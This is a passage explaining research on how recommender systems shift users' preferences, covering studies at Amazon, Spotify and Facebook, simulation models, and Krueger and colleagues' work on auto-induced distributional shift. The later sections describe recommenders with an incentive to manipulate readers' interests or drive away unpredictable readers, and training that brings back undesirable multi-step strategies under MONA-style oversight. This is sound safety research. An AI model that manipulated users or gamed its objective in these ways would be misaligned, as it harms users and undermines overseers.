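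Reweighting can't correct for an item the system never showed, because the item has no clicks to reweight. Raising its propensity from zero to a floor of 0.01 doesn't change this. If a platform drops travel videos in April, it can't tell from its logs which users have lost interest in travel and which miss the videos. A choice model can estimate users' tastes for unseen items, but only by assuming that they follow from tastes for seen ones. The alternative is to show the item to some users at random, as YouTube did with a share of its recommendations.

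Even a perfect correction would not reveal what caused the change. It would show that a person's taste for cooking grew between March and April, but not how much it would have grown under a baseline.

### Traffic spikes on Amazon

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, found a way to get a baseline from logs. They wanted to know how many visits to Amazon's product pages happened only because of a recommendation. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. The researchers call this a convenience click, because the recommendation only saved the shopper a search.

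The data covered nine months of browsing, starting in September 2013, by 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar and agreed to share their activity. Codes in Amazon's links showed whether a visitor arrived by searching or by clicking a recommendation. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations.

The method relies on sudden spikes in visits to one product while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stay level. Because demand for the recommended product has not changed, the researchers attribute any extra clicks on it to the recommendation. Suppose a page normally gets 25 visits a day and 3 clicks on a recommended product, but one day it gets 225 visits and 9 clicks. The 200 extra visits brought 6 extra clicks, so the recommendation causes clicks on 3% of visits. On a normal day, it therefore causes 0.75 of the 3 clicks, and the other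 2.25 are convenience clicks.

Requiring level demand for the recommended products rules out many cases that look useful. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on *The Colbert Report* in 2013, interest in his older books presumably rose too, so clicks to them from the new book's page are weak evidence of the recommendations' effect. Sharma and colleagues looked for days when a product received at least five times its usual traffic and found 4,774 such spikes. They kept the roughly 90% in which direct visits to each recommended product varied by no more than 30% of the size of the spike.

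Sharma and colleagues estimated a causal click rate of about 3%, which implies only about a quarter of clicks on recommendations were due to the recommender. If this held across the whole site, recommendations would account for about 8% of product-page visits instead of 30%. They note that this agrees with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by 5–9%.

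They consider a quarter an upper limit, since shoppers would search harder if the whole site stopped recommending. However, the estimate comes from unusual shoppers and products, as e-books and visitors with a strong interest in the type of product were over-represented among the spikes. The study also covered only the "customers who bought this also bought" list, which is the same for every visitor. Spotify's much higher estimate of 93% concerns personalised suggestions and a different kind of choice. Both studies measured whether people took up a particular recommendation, not whether it changed what they liked.

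### Two weeks of podcast recommendations

With random assignment, researchers don't need to look for spikes. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed an experiment from April and May 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. A neural network chose the treatment group's podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The control group got the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. Spotify fixed both lists in advance and hid the row once a user had tried any podcast.

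Over two weeks, the treatment group played 28.9% more podcasts. Most of the increase came from first-time podcast listeners, whose number rose by 36%. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all of someone's listening falls into one of Spotify's 13 podcast categories and about 0.69 if it divides evenly between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. That comparison is not strictly causal, because the treatment changed who became a listener. Assuming that age, gender and length of membership account for how people who would have listened under either list differ from the rest, they estimated that the treatment lowered entropy by 0.07 in this group. Listeners in the treatment group also had less in common with one another.

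Podcast plays that began outside the home screen, for instance through search, were 10.5% higher in the treatment group and covered slightly fewer categories. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations could change preferences, but users who discover a podcast on the home screen and search for the next episode would produce the same result.

Data from the following eleven weeks help to decide between these readings. The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some vanished, both on the home screen and elsewhere. If the fortnight had changed people's tastes much, those who had seen personalised lists should have kept choosing differently. However, Spotify removed the row for a while and then, in late May, gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent place, so the later weeks have no true control group.

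The effect lasted longer in the sleep-video experiment than in Spotify's test, with late-night use still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost. One possible reason is that the short-video platform kept updating its recommendations based on the clicks the boost had produced. Spotify's lists were fixed during the test, so they could not respond to clicks.

By Bae's novelty score, every podcast played in the Spotify logs would be new to the user in both groups, because no one had played a podcast before. The effect of personalisation appears only in the difference between the groups, and only relative to a list of popular podcasts, which is itself a kind of recommendation.

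### Watch time and typed requests

All these measures treat what people do as evidence of what they want. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) notes that someone may watch a video to the end out of enjoyment or fear, or to check whether it is true, and that watch time is not a reliable way to distinguish these motives. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. In a drift score computed from logs, those two weeks would look like a strong new interest.

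Platforms have begun to collect users' stated preferences as well as logs of their behavior. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook users can now type what they want to see more or less of, and a language model interprets the request. Recommendations can change within the same session. The system combines the typed text with what it infers from likes, comments and viewing, but the announcement doesn't give their relative weights. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, notes that Facebook's ranking systems still decide what appears.

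Suppose someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches every one that appears. The viewing record, which suggests a steady or growing interest, is the better guide to what drives their choices at the moment, but the request may better reflect what they want over the long run. A system that treats the request as one signal among many may gradually return to showing more of the videos, because each one watched counts against the request. Trattner argues that an explicit instruction to pause or remove a topic should hold for its stated duration unless the user changes it. Threads, another Meta service, lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*.

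Typed requests are also an imperfect measure of preference. They come only from people who bother to use the controls, and some may ask for what they think they ought to watch. People can only ask for things they have heard of, and a feed that has shown nothing but football for a year may limit what those are. Trattner proposes checking whether excluded topics return early, and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline. Those checks would test whether the platform honours the request. To find out whether the feed had changed people's wishes, researchers would have to ask the same people again months later, along with a comparison group whose feeds had worked differently.

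## Facebook's study of preferences that reinforce themselves

Live tests measure what people watch, and drift scores measure how their clicks change, but neither isolates how one more recommendation changes a person's preferences. Some researchers therefore assume a rule for that effect, combine it with a simple recommender and calculate how the user's preferences develop. A team from Facebook and Harvard did this in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021). Their recommender only tries to predict the user's next reaction and does not plan ahead, yet the user's preferences keep getting stronger. A slight initial preference is enough to start this, without the chance showings in the ten-step example.

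### Interest that runs away

The Facebook paper responds to an earlier model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). The model represents a user's interest in each item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. A standard formula converts this number into the probability of a click, which is 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and over 99% at 5. After each slate of recommendations, the interests change depending on what the user clicked. This makes interest a dynamical system, in which a rule computes each state from the one before, possibly with some randomness.

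Jiang and colleagues measure how far interest has moved from where it began:

*distance(t) = √ Σ [μₜ(a) − μ₀(a)]²*

Here μₜ(a) is the interest in item a at step t, and the sum runs over all items. If a user's interests in two items go from 0.5 and −0.5 to 3.5 and −4.5, the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Interest is weakly degenerate if the distance is certain to eventually exceed any limit, even if it then shrinks again. It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it.

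Jiang and colleagues distinguish "echo chamber" from "filter bubble", two terms that people often use interchangeably. An echo chamber is a rise or fall in a user's interest in something because of repeated exposure to it. A filter bubble is the system's selection of a limited range of content. To study the echo chamber alone, they remove that selection and show the user the same item forever.

The simplest rule the study considers is μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, where μₜ is the user's interest at step t. If b is zero and interest starts at 1, then after 50 steps it reaches about 117 when k is 0.1 and falls to about 0.005 when k is −0.1. The recommender behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from the sign of k.

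The study also includes proofs for rules that involve chance. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest have some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Interest that moved back towards its starting point nine times out of ten could meet this condition, because a long enough run of outward moves will happen eventually. Strong degeneracy also requires outward moves to outweigh inward ones on average once interest is far from the middle. Only the strong form describes a person who ends up at an extreme and stays there.

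Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and compared five recommenders. One chose at random, two learned from clicks while still trying items they knew little about, one knew the user's interests exactly and showed the top five, and one picked the items whose appeal would grow fastest. Interests moved away from their starting values under all five, fastest under the last and slowest under the random one. The simulation's rule for how interests change therefore determined whether they kept moving away, and the recommender determined how quickly. If the random feed is the baseline, the shift a recommender induces is only the difference between its speed and the random feed's.

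In this model, adding a little noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up drift, because the system happened to find items whose appeal grew faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed drift. To limit drift, the researchers favour continual random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time. With a fixed catalogue, the system has to keep showing some item indefinitely.

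### A user who stays one step ahead

Kalimeris and colleagues object that this model has no realistic recommender and treats items as unrelated, whereas real systems infer that a user who likes one cooking video may like another. Their own recommender uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. If a user's numbers for comedy and violence are 0.6 and −0.2, and a film's are 1 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which the same standard formula converts into a 62% chance that the user likes the film.

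The system picks items at random, with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score. An item that scores 1 is about seven times as likely to appear as one that scores 0 when β is 2, but only 1.6 times as likely when β is 0.5. After each reaction, the system adjusts the user's numbers to make its predictions more accurate.

The assumption about drift is that users lean a little further than the system predicts, in whichever direction they already lean:

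*true chance of liking = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)*

Here σ(s) is the system's prediction, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity. The factor α, which equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the film with a score of 0.5 and a user with a sensitivity of 0.5, the system predicts 62% but the true chance is 79%. At a score of −0.5, it predicts 38% and the true chance is 21%. The function r is largest at scores of about ±0.7 and close to zero beyond ±2, which reflects the assumption that people with firm opinions rarely change them much.

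When the system notices that the user likes comedies more than predicted, it raises the score. But the true chance depends on the score, so it rises too, and the system is behind again. A fixed point would be a set of user numbers at which this chase stops, so that the average update is zero. That average is

*update = η × Σ f(x) × [true chance − σ(s)] × x*

where η is the learning rate, f(x) is the probability of recommending item x, and the last x stands for the item's list of numbers. The term in square brackets always has the same sign as the score. Each item the user leans towards therefore pulls the user's numbers towards it, and each item the user leans away from pushes them further off. Both effects lengthen the user's list of numbers, treated as an arrow.

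The arrow can stop growing only if every score is zero. If the items vary in all the features the system uses, this happens only when the user's own numbers are all zero. The only fixed point is therefore a user with no leanings, and it is unstable because any leaning, however small, grows. Kalimeris and colleagues thus prove that no stable fixed point exists under the "mild condition" that the items vary in this way.

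The proof does not show that preferences change much in a realistic time. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed as an open question, but their formulas give it for the simplest case, with one item, one feature with a value of 1, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. If the starting score is 0.1, the system predicts a 52% chance of liking. The prediction rises to 66% after 5 steps, 78% after 10 and 84% after 20. It takes about 120 steps to reach 90%, and more than 5,000 to reach 95%. If the starting score is −0.1, the prediction falls symmetrically, to 22% after 10 steps. Two people whose predictions began five percentage points apart are then 56 points apart, though neither prediction moves much after that.

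The team ran larger simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real ratings of films and songs. The chance of liking an item moved towards 1 or 0 depending on the item's initial score, and recommendations concentrated on items similar to the user's first preferences. This happened faster for more sensitive users and when the system chose less randomly. In another simulation, 1% of the items represented problematic content, such as violence or nudity, which the users initially liked somewhat. The system showed them this content more and more. Cutting its share of the catalogue to 0.1% did not stop the rise, because ordinary items that resembled it served as a bridge to it.

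They propose updating individual users' numbers more slowly, especially those that are already large, so that recommendations stay more varied and preferences strengthen less. This works in the simulation partly because the model computes a person's true tastes from the system's own estimate, so slowing changes in the estimate also slows changes in the person's tastes. If an engineer reset the stored numbers to zero, the simulated user would instantly have a 50% chance of liking everything. Curmei and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, noting that the estimate acts directly on the true preferences, which may not be how recommendations affect people.

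### Three weeks with fewer borderline videos

Changing the learning rate was not feasible in Facebook's production system, so the team tested a simpler intervention on its video recommender. They selected users for whom borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, made up more than a quarter of the videos shown over a week. A classifier identified these videos. For 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for three weeks. Another 37,000 users served as a control group.

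Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start, but the treated group saw less and less over the following weeks. The treated group's overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. Facebook's own summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the increase as 2%, not "up to 2%".

This is good evidence that demoting the videos did not reduce interactions on Facebook over three weeks, but it is not evidence that users' preferences had drifted towards the videos or that the change moved them back. The team counted the videos people saw and their reactions to them. The widening gap in exposure could come from the system alone, since showing the videos less often produces fewer clicks, which lower their future scores. The paper reports neither a later test of both groups on the same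 videos nor a survey.

The gain also fits the team's model poorly. In the model, a user who leans towards some kind of video likes it even more than the system predicts, so demoting it should reduce positive reactions. Perhaps the ranker had overestimated how much these users liked the videos, or the users had grown tired of them. People may also watch such videos but not like or comment on them where friends can see. In any of these cases, users would interact more with the replacements even if their tastes had not changed over the three weeks.

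### What retraining does by itself

In the Facebook model, the user's taste and the system's estimate of it drive changes in each other. Other simulations keep the user's taste nearly fixed and show how much a system can change by learning from the effects of its own recommendations.

The clearest example is *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used phone location records from 2016 and 2017 to simulate restaurant visits by 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago. The simulation covered about three years and kept the times of residents' real trips. Whenever they went out to eat, the system suggested up to 20 places within reach, and in the main setting they always chose one of them. Each venue had a weekly capacity, and the system retrained every week on the previous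 four months of visits.

The control is the same recommender trained only once, so the difference between the two comes from retraining. With retraining, 21–71% of venues received no simulated visits in the final three months, depending on the city and algorithm, compared with 5–30% without it. Weng and colleagues calculate the share of unvisited venues due to retraining by dividing the difference between the two figures by the figure with retraining. For example, if 50% of venues go unvisited with retraining and 20% without, the share is 60%. Across all cities and algorithms, the share was between 55% and 75%.

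A restaurant with no visits for four months drops out of the training data, so the system stops recommending it and it gets no more visits. This doesn't reflect a change in taste, because the simulated residents in the main setting have no tastes and pick from the list in proportion to the system's scores. The size of the loss depends on residents following the recommendations, since a resident who ignored them would go back to a place from the original records. "Disappearance" means that a restaurant loses the simulated residents' visits, not that it closes.

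Weng and colleagues measured how evenly people's time in venues was spread among four income groups, on a scale from 0 for an even mix to 1 for meeting only one group. In Boston, the real figure was 0.291. A recommender that suggested each person's most-visited places raised it to 0.353, while one based on where everyone tends to go next lowered it to 0.182. Retraining moved both results further from the real figure, in opposite directions. The first recommender was also the most accurate at predicting past visits, so a company choosing by accuracy would pick the one that separated people most.

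*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) follows up on the Amazon simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues and complicates its finding that each shopper's purchases became more varied. The researchers retrained eight recommenders monthly for two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm data. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user takes an item from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. By the end, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially in music. But within each simulation, individual variety fell month after month at every adoption rate, so the researchers call the apparent gain illusory.

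That conclusion depends on the baseline. Variety fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be responsible for that part of the decline. On Last.fm, subtracting that part leaves an induced change towards more variety, even though each listener's variety was falling. The measure of variety may add to the decline, because it depends on how evenly a person's purchases or plays are spread across items. If someone has bought ten products once each, the distribution is perfectly even, and the first repeat purchase makes it less even.

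The baseline, in which simulated users choose for themselves, also follows an assumed rule. Of the items these users consider, 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are their own past favourites and 20% are unfamiliar, which favours repetition even without an algorithm. There is firmer evidence, at least for shopping, that recommendations concentrate demand on fewer products. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean purchases are spread less equally across products, one recommender raised inequality from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everyone did.

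### Reinforcement, boredom and recoil

If users' tastes do change, the direction depends on the rule the modeller chooses. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, assume that users' tastes move towards what is recommended, while the algorithm treats those tastes as fixed. Under some conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population likes. But the more it favours items that already do well over trying others, the more it can polarise users.

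Other rules produce different results even when the recommender behaves the same way. In the table below, a system shows the same item at every step to a person whose interest in it starts at 0.2. The numbers are invented, and the last three rules simplify models that Curmei and colleagues take from psychology.

| Rule | Effect of each step | After 1 step | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
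| Reinforcement | Interest grows by a tenth | 0.22 | 1.35 | 23.5 |
| Mere exposure | Interest moves a tenth of the way towards 1 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Adaptation | Interest moves a tenth of the way back to a baseline of 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Recoil | Interest moves a tenth of the way towards −1 | 0.08 | −0.85 | −0.99 |

Reinforcement and mere exposure both describe people coming to like what they see, but only reinforcement can continue without limit. Under mere exposure, the pull weakens as the person's taste approaches the item. Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay bounded under mere exposure, adaptation, conditioning or any mixture of the three, whatever the system recommends. They argue that unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible, which counts against the model of Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' results also hold on a bounded scale if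 degeneracy means approaching the end of it, which partly answers the objection. But near that end, users in the model click with near certainty, which real people rarely do.

Adaptation is the form of satiation in which the novelty wears off. Because preferences return to the baseline whatever the system shows, the induced shift is zero in the long run, even if the person's tastes change a lot in the meantime. Recoil comes from the conditioning model, in which people compare each item with what they have come to expect. A pleasant surprise moves them towards the item, and a disappointment moves them towards its opposite. When a system always shows the current favourite, interest builds until expectations catch up, then collapses as the user gets bored, and later builds again around something else.

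Jiang and colleagues' simulation also contains a self-limiting rule. Each item has a step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, which the model adds to interest after a click and subtracts when the user ignores the item. As the rule is written, interest runs to an extreme only for items with positive steps, although they state that it does so for every item. With a negative step, a click lowers interest and ignoring the item raises it, so interest hovers around zero. The recommenders that learned from clicks concentrated on the items with positive steps.

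*Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* presents a 2026 model by Samsun Knight, a marketing researcher at the University of Toronto, in which enjoyment rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls as boredom sets in. Suppose a listener rates a new genre 2 out of 10 in the first month, 4 in the second and 7 in the third, while a familiar genre slips from 6 to 5 to 4. A one-month test would pick the familiar genre, so the listener would never hear the new one long enough to enjoy it. In a second mechanism, a platform mistakenly treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality. It can come to predict behaviour very accurately because its own recommendations cause the boredom it predicts.

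In this model, a moderately inaccurate recommender can leave listeners better off than a precise one. Its mistakes give them a break from overplayed favourites and help unfamiliar music catch on. Too many mistakes hurt because the system loses useful information about what people like. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite effect for small errors, mainly because the two models assume different rules. The studies also measure different outcomes, with Jiang and colleagues tracking how fast interests become extreme and Knight tracking how much listeners enjoy what they hear.

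Psychological experiments support parts of several rules but cover short periods. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. That is weak evidence about how people respond to a genre they hear for years. Curmei and colleagues' own models are untested on real recommender data, and they know of no psychological evidence for the swings that their conditioning model produces. They also show that common measures can miss the problem. When preferences followed the mere-exposure rule, a recommender that kept pushing users in the direction their tastes had just moved achieved both higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard one.

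The rules make different predictions that a platform could test. Under mere exposure, a user's ratings should stay fairly steady while the content changes, and under conditioning they should swing up and down. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Knight's paper uses no subscriber data and proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with ones chosen by human curators. Knight's argument implies that this comparison would have to run much longer than a typical platform test, which lasts weeks or months, since tastes in music can take years to form.

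## A simulated news feed in which the training method increased drift

In the Facebook model, preferences strengthen because of an assumption about how users respond to what they see. Krueger and colleagues kept the rules for their simulated users fixed and varied the training method. In their news feed, users' interests moved further when the researchers added a second layer of training, although the recommender's goal stayed the same.

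The general effect is called auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself caused. A crash-prediction system trained on summer data will meet different data once it snows, but that shift is not auto-induced because the system did not cause the snow. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake earlier does cause a shift in its own data, and a beneficial one. For a recommender, the term covers changes in both who visits and what a given visitor wants.

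If some readers of a news site are hard to predict, a recommender has an incentive to drive them away. Training on immediate clicks alone usually hides this incentive, but engineers can reveal it by also comparing several recommenders and keeping the ones with the best accuracy later on. Revealing the incentive means that a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner might still not do so, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

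This makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a recommender that keeps its awkward readers may have no incentive to lose them or may be bad at losing them. Krueger and colleagues therefore built what they call unit tests, tasks so simple that any learner should pursue an incentive once it is revealed.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

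| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor above 0.5, cooperating is the better policy. With a factor of zero, the learner should defect every time, and it passes the test by doing so. Cooperation would mean that training had taught it to give up reward now for better conditions later, much as a recommender might show a reader a slightly worse article today to make the reader more predictable next week.

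The learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting, and REINFORCE adjusts it with a discount factor of zero. Learners trained this way almost always passed.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. Many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the game. This ordinary training is called the inner loop. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts every learner's learning rate. The outer loop scored each learner only on its reward in the last round of the interval, so neither loop added up rewards over time. Many of the learners still ended up cooperating, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent.

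In a small example of how this happens, five learners with no inner loop have all been cooperating when learner 1 switches to defecting. After every round, the outer loop copies the best learner over the worst. Krueger and colleagues work through the first two rounds. The later rounds follow from the reward table, assuming learner 1 is replaced first when it ties with learner 2.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | What the outer loop does next |
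|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2, so both defect |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Copies learner 2 over learner 1, so both still defect |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 again |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 again |
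| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finds no difference between learners |

Defecting raises a learner's reward for one round, but the learner is then replaced. The outer loop evaluates only single rounds, but a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current reward reflects its past behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues suspected that the cooperation had two causes, this correlation and a longer time horizon, and tested each separately. To test the longer horizon, they replaced the copying with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to maximise total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. To test the correlation, they removed the outer loop and switched to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor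 of zero, each estimate is an average of past immediate rewards.

If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its moves. It mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. The learner also picks at random in one round out of ten. During a cooperative streak, a random defection gives a reward of 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher than the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting, repeatedly receives −0.5, and goes back to cooperating when the estimate for defecting has fallen again.

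In three of the first five runs, the Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time, with both estimates staying close to −0.07. Across 30 runs, 10 showed this behaviour, and it was still present in some runs of 50,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues had given each learner one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and set the previous move to cooperation. Without these starting conditions, every learner settled on defecting. The result shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often Q-learning would go wrong in practice.

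Theory helps to explain why the cooperating learners kept switching. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies tasks in which the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as on the action it takes. One is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone who can predict the player's choice sets the payoffs beforehand. Dividing its rewards by ten and subtracting one gives the rewards in the unit test. The paper proves that if a Q-learner settles on a policy, each action it takes must be the best one available given that policy. In the unit test, only constant defection meets this condition, so a learner that mostly cooperates can't have settled. The proof covers learners whose rate of random choices falls towards zero, whereas Krueger and colleagues kept the rate at one in ten. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*,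 from 2022, reports that Q-learners playing each other in simulated prisoner's dilemmas can also cycle irregularly between cooperation and defection, over a wide range of payoffs. Those learners had no memory of earlier moves, which rules out retaliation as the cause.

### Ten kinds of reader

The news simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a level of interest in every type of article and a level of loyalty that determines its share of visits. At each step, the simulation draws a reader, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the reader clicks on something according to their interests. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click from the reader's type.

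The top article then changes the reader type in two ways:

*new loyalty = loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article*

*new interest in the top article = interest + 0.003*

After the second change, the simulation rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, which means that a rise in one interest lowers the others. Krueger and colleagues base the loyalty rule on self-selection, since people return to a site that suits them. They base the interest rule on the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it. Applying a finding about belief to interest in a topic is a large step, and they call the whole environment an "extremely crude representation of reality".

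Each trial had 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the same starting readership. In one condition, the outer loop replaced the four least accurate recommenders with copies of the four most accurate every ten steps. In the other, all 20 trained without copying. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of each condition, using the same random seeds for both.

They measured two kinds of change. For readers' interests, they used the cosine distance between a type's interests at the start and its interests now. Since the squares always add up to 1, this is:

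*cosine distance = 1 − Σ (starting interest × current interest)*

For the readership, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares each type's share of visits with its starting share:

*KL divergence = Σ current share × ln(current share / starting share)*

Suppose a site has two types of reader, each making half the visits, and clicks on sport go up. If the type that likes sport now makes 90% of the visits and nobody's interests have changed, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the cosine distance is 0. If both types visit as often as before, but one type's interests in sport and politics have gone from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.6, that type's cosine distance is 0.04 and the KL divergence is 0. A click log might show the same rise in both cases. The study's main contribution to measuring drift is that it measures changes in readers' interests separately from readers leaving.

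The separation requires observing readers' interests directly, which is possible in the simulation but not on a platform with real users. No simulated reader ever leaves for good, so "departed" here means that the types that gain loyalty more slowly make up a shrinking share of visits.

### More drift at the same accuracy

The recommenders became accurate sooner with the outer loop. Interests and readership both changed faster, and interests also changed more by the end. The readership typically shrank to a single type in a few hundred steps, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.3 when ten types start with equal shares.

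A more accurate recommender should cause some extra drift in this environment, because it shows readers their favourite topic more often and every showing strengthens the interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the outer loop with ordinary training at equal accuracy. At low accuracy, the outer loop was associated with less drift. Above 60% accuracy, it was associated with more drift, both in interests and in readership. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders respond to the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

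Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is useful but imperfect, because drift itself makes readers easier to predict. A recommender can be right 70% of the time because it learned its readers well or because they became easier to predict. The extra drift above the threshold suggests that the outer loop favoured recommenders of the second kind.

The threshold has no meaning outside the simulation. Under the appendix's click formula, even a perfect recommender could predict the right article only about 24% of the time, because rescaling keeps the interests too close together, so the program that produced the results must have used a sharper rule. The results also held only when the starting readership was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

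Krueger and colleagues stress that they built drift into the environment, where readers' interest in the top article rises whatever the recommender does. The amount of drift is therefore not evidence of how much occurs on real news sites. However, the difference between two training methods applied to the same simulated readers supports the claim that an outer loop can make drift faster and larger without any change to the recommender's stated goal.

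### Moving the recommenders around

Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Since the outer loop compares learners with one another, helping a rival lowers a learner's own chance of being copied. In the unit tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and copying after every round. None of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating.

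In the news simulation, swapping did not significantly change how fast or how far readers drifted under the outer loop. The copies of the readership start out identical but diverge, so the best article for a given type of reader in one copy may not be the best in another. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly slowed the recommenders' learning.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ran a version of the same simulation with 100 random seeds. Swapping reduced drift at first, when it slowed learning. Later, the variety of readerships made the recommenders more accurate, and drift became higher than without swapping. They also included a recommender that chose at random, which Krueger and colleagues had not. Interests drifted under it too, so some of the drift in every condition would have happened without any learning.

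Farquhar and colleagues' own remedy changes how the outer loop scores recommenders. It calculates how accurate each one would have been if it had not changed readers' interests, so changing them does not improve its score. This requires an assumption about how interests would otherwise have developed. They tried freezing interests at their starting values, simulating them under a random recommender, and letting each reader type's interest in its favourite topic grow slightly at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, and the random-recommender version did marginally better. The change in readership continued as before, which they intended because they consider it acceptable to build loyalty through good service.

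Interests still drifted, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topic. Removing the incentive to change people therefore protects them only if they are fairly stable when nobody is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and note that it is hard to prove. Later work on deliberately short-sighted training has a related weakness. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train systems on immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. They find that undesirable multi-step strategies can return if that judgement depends on observed outcomes.

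### An outer loop at YouTube

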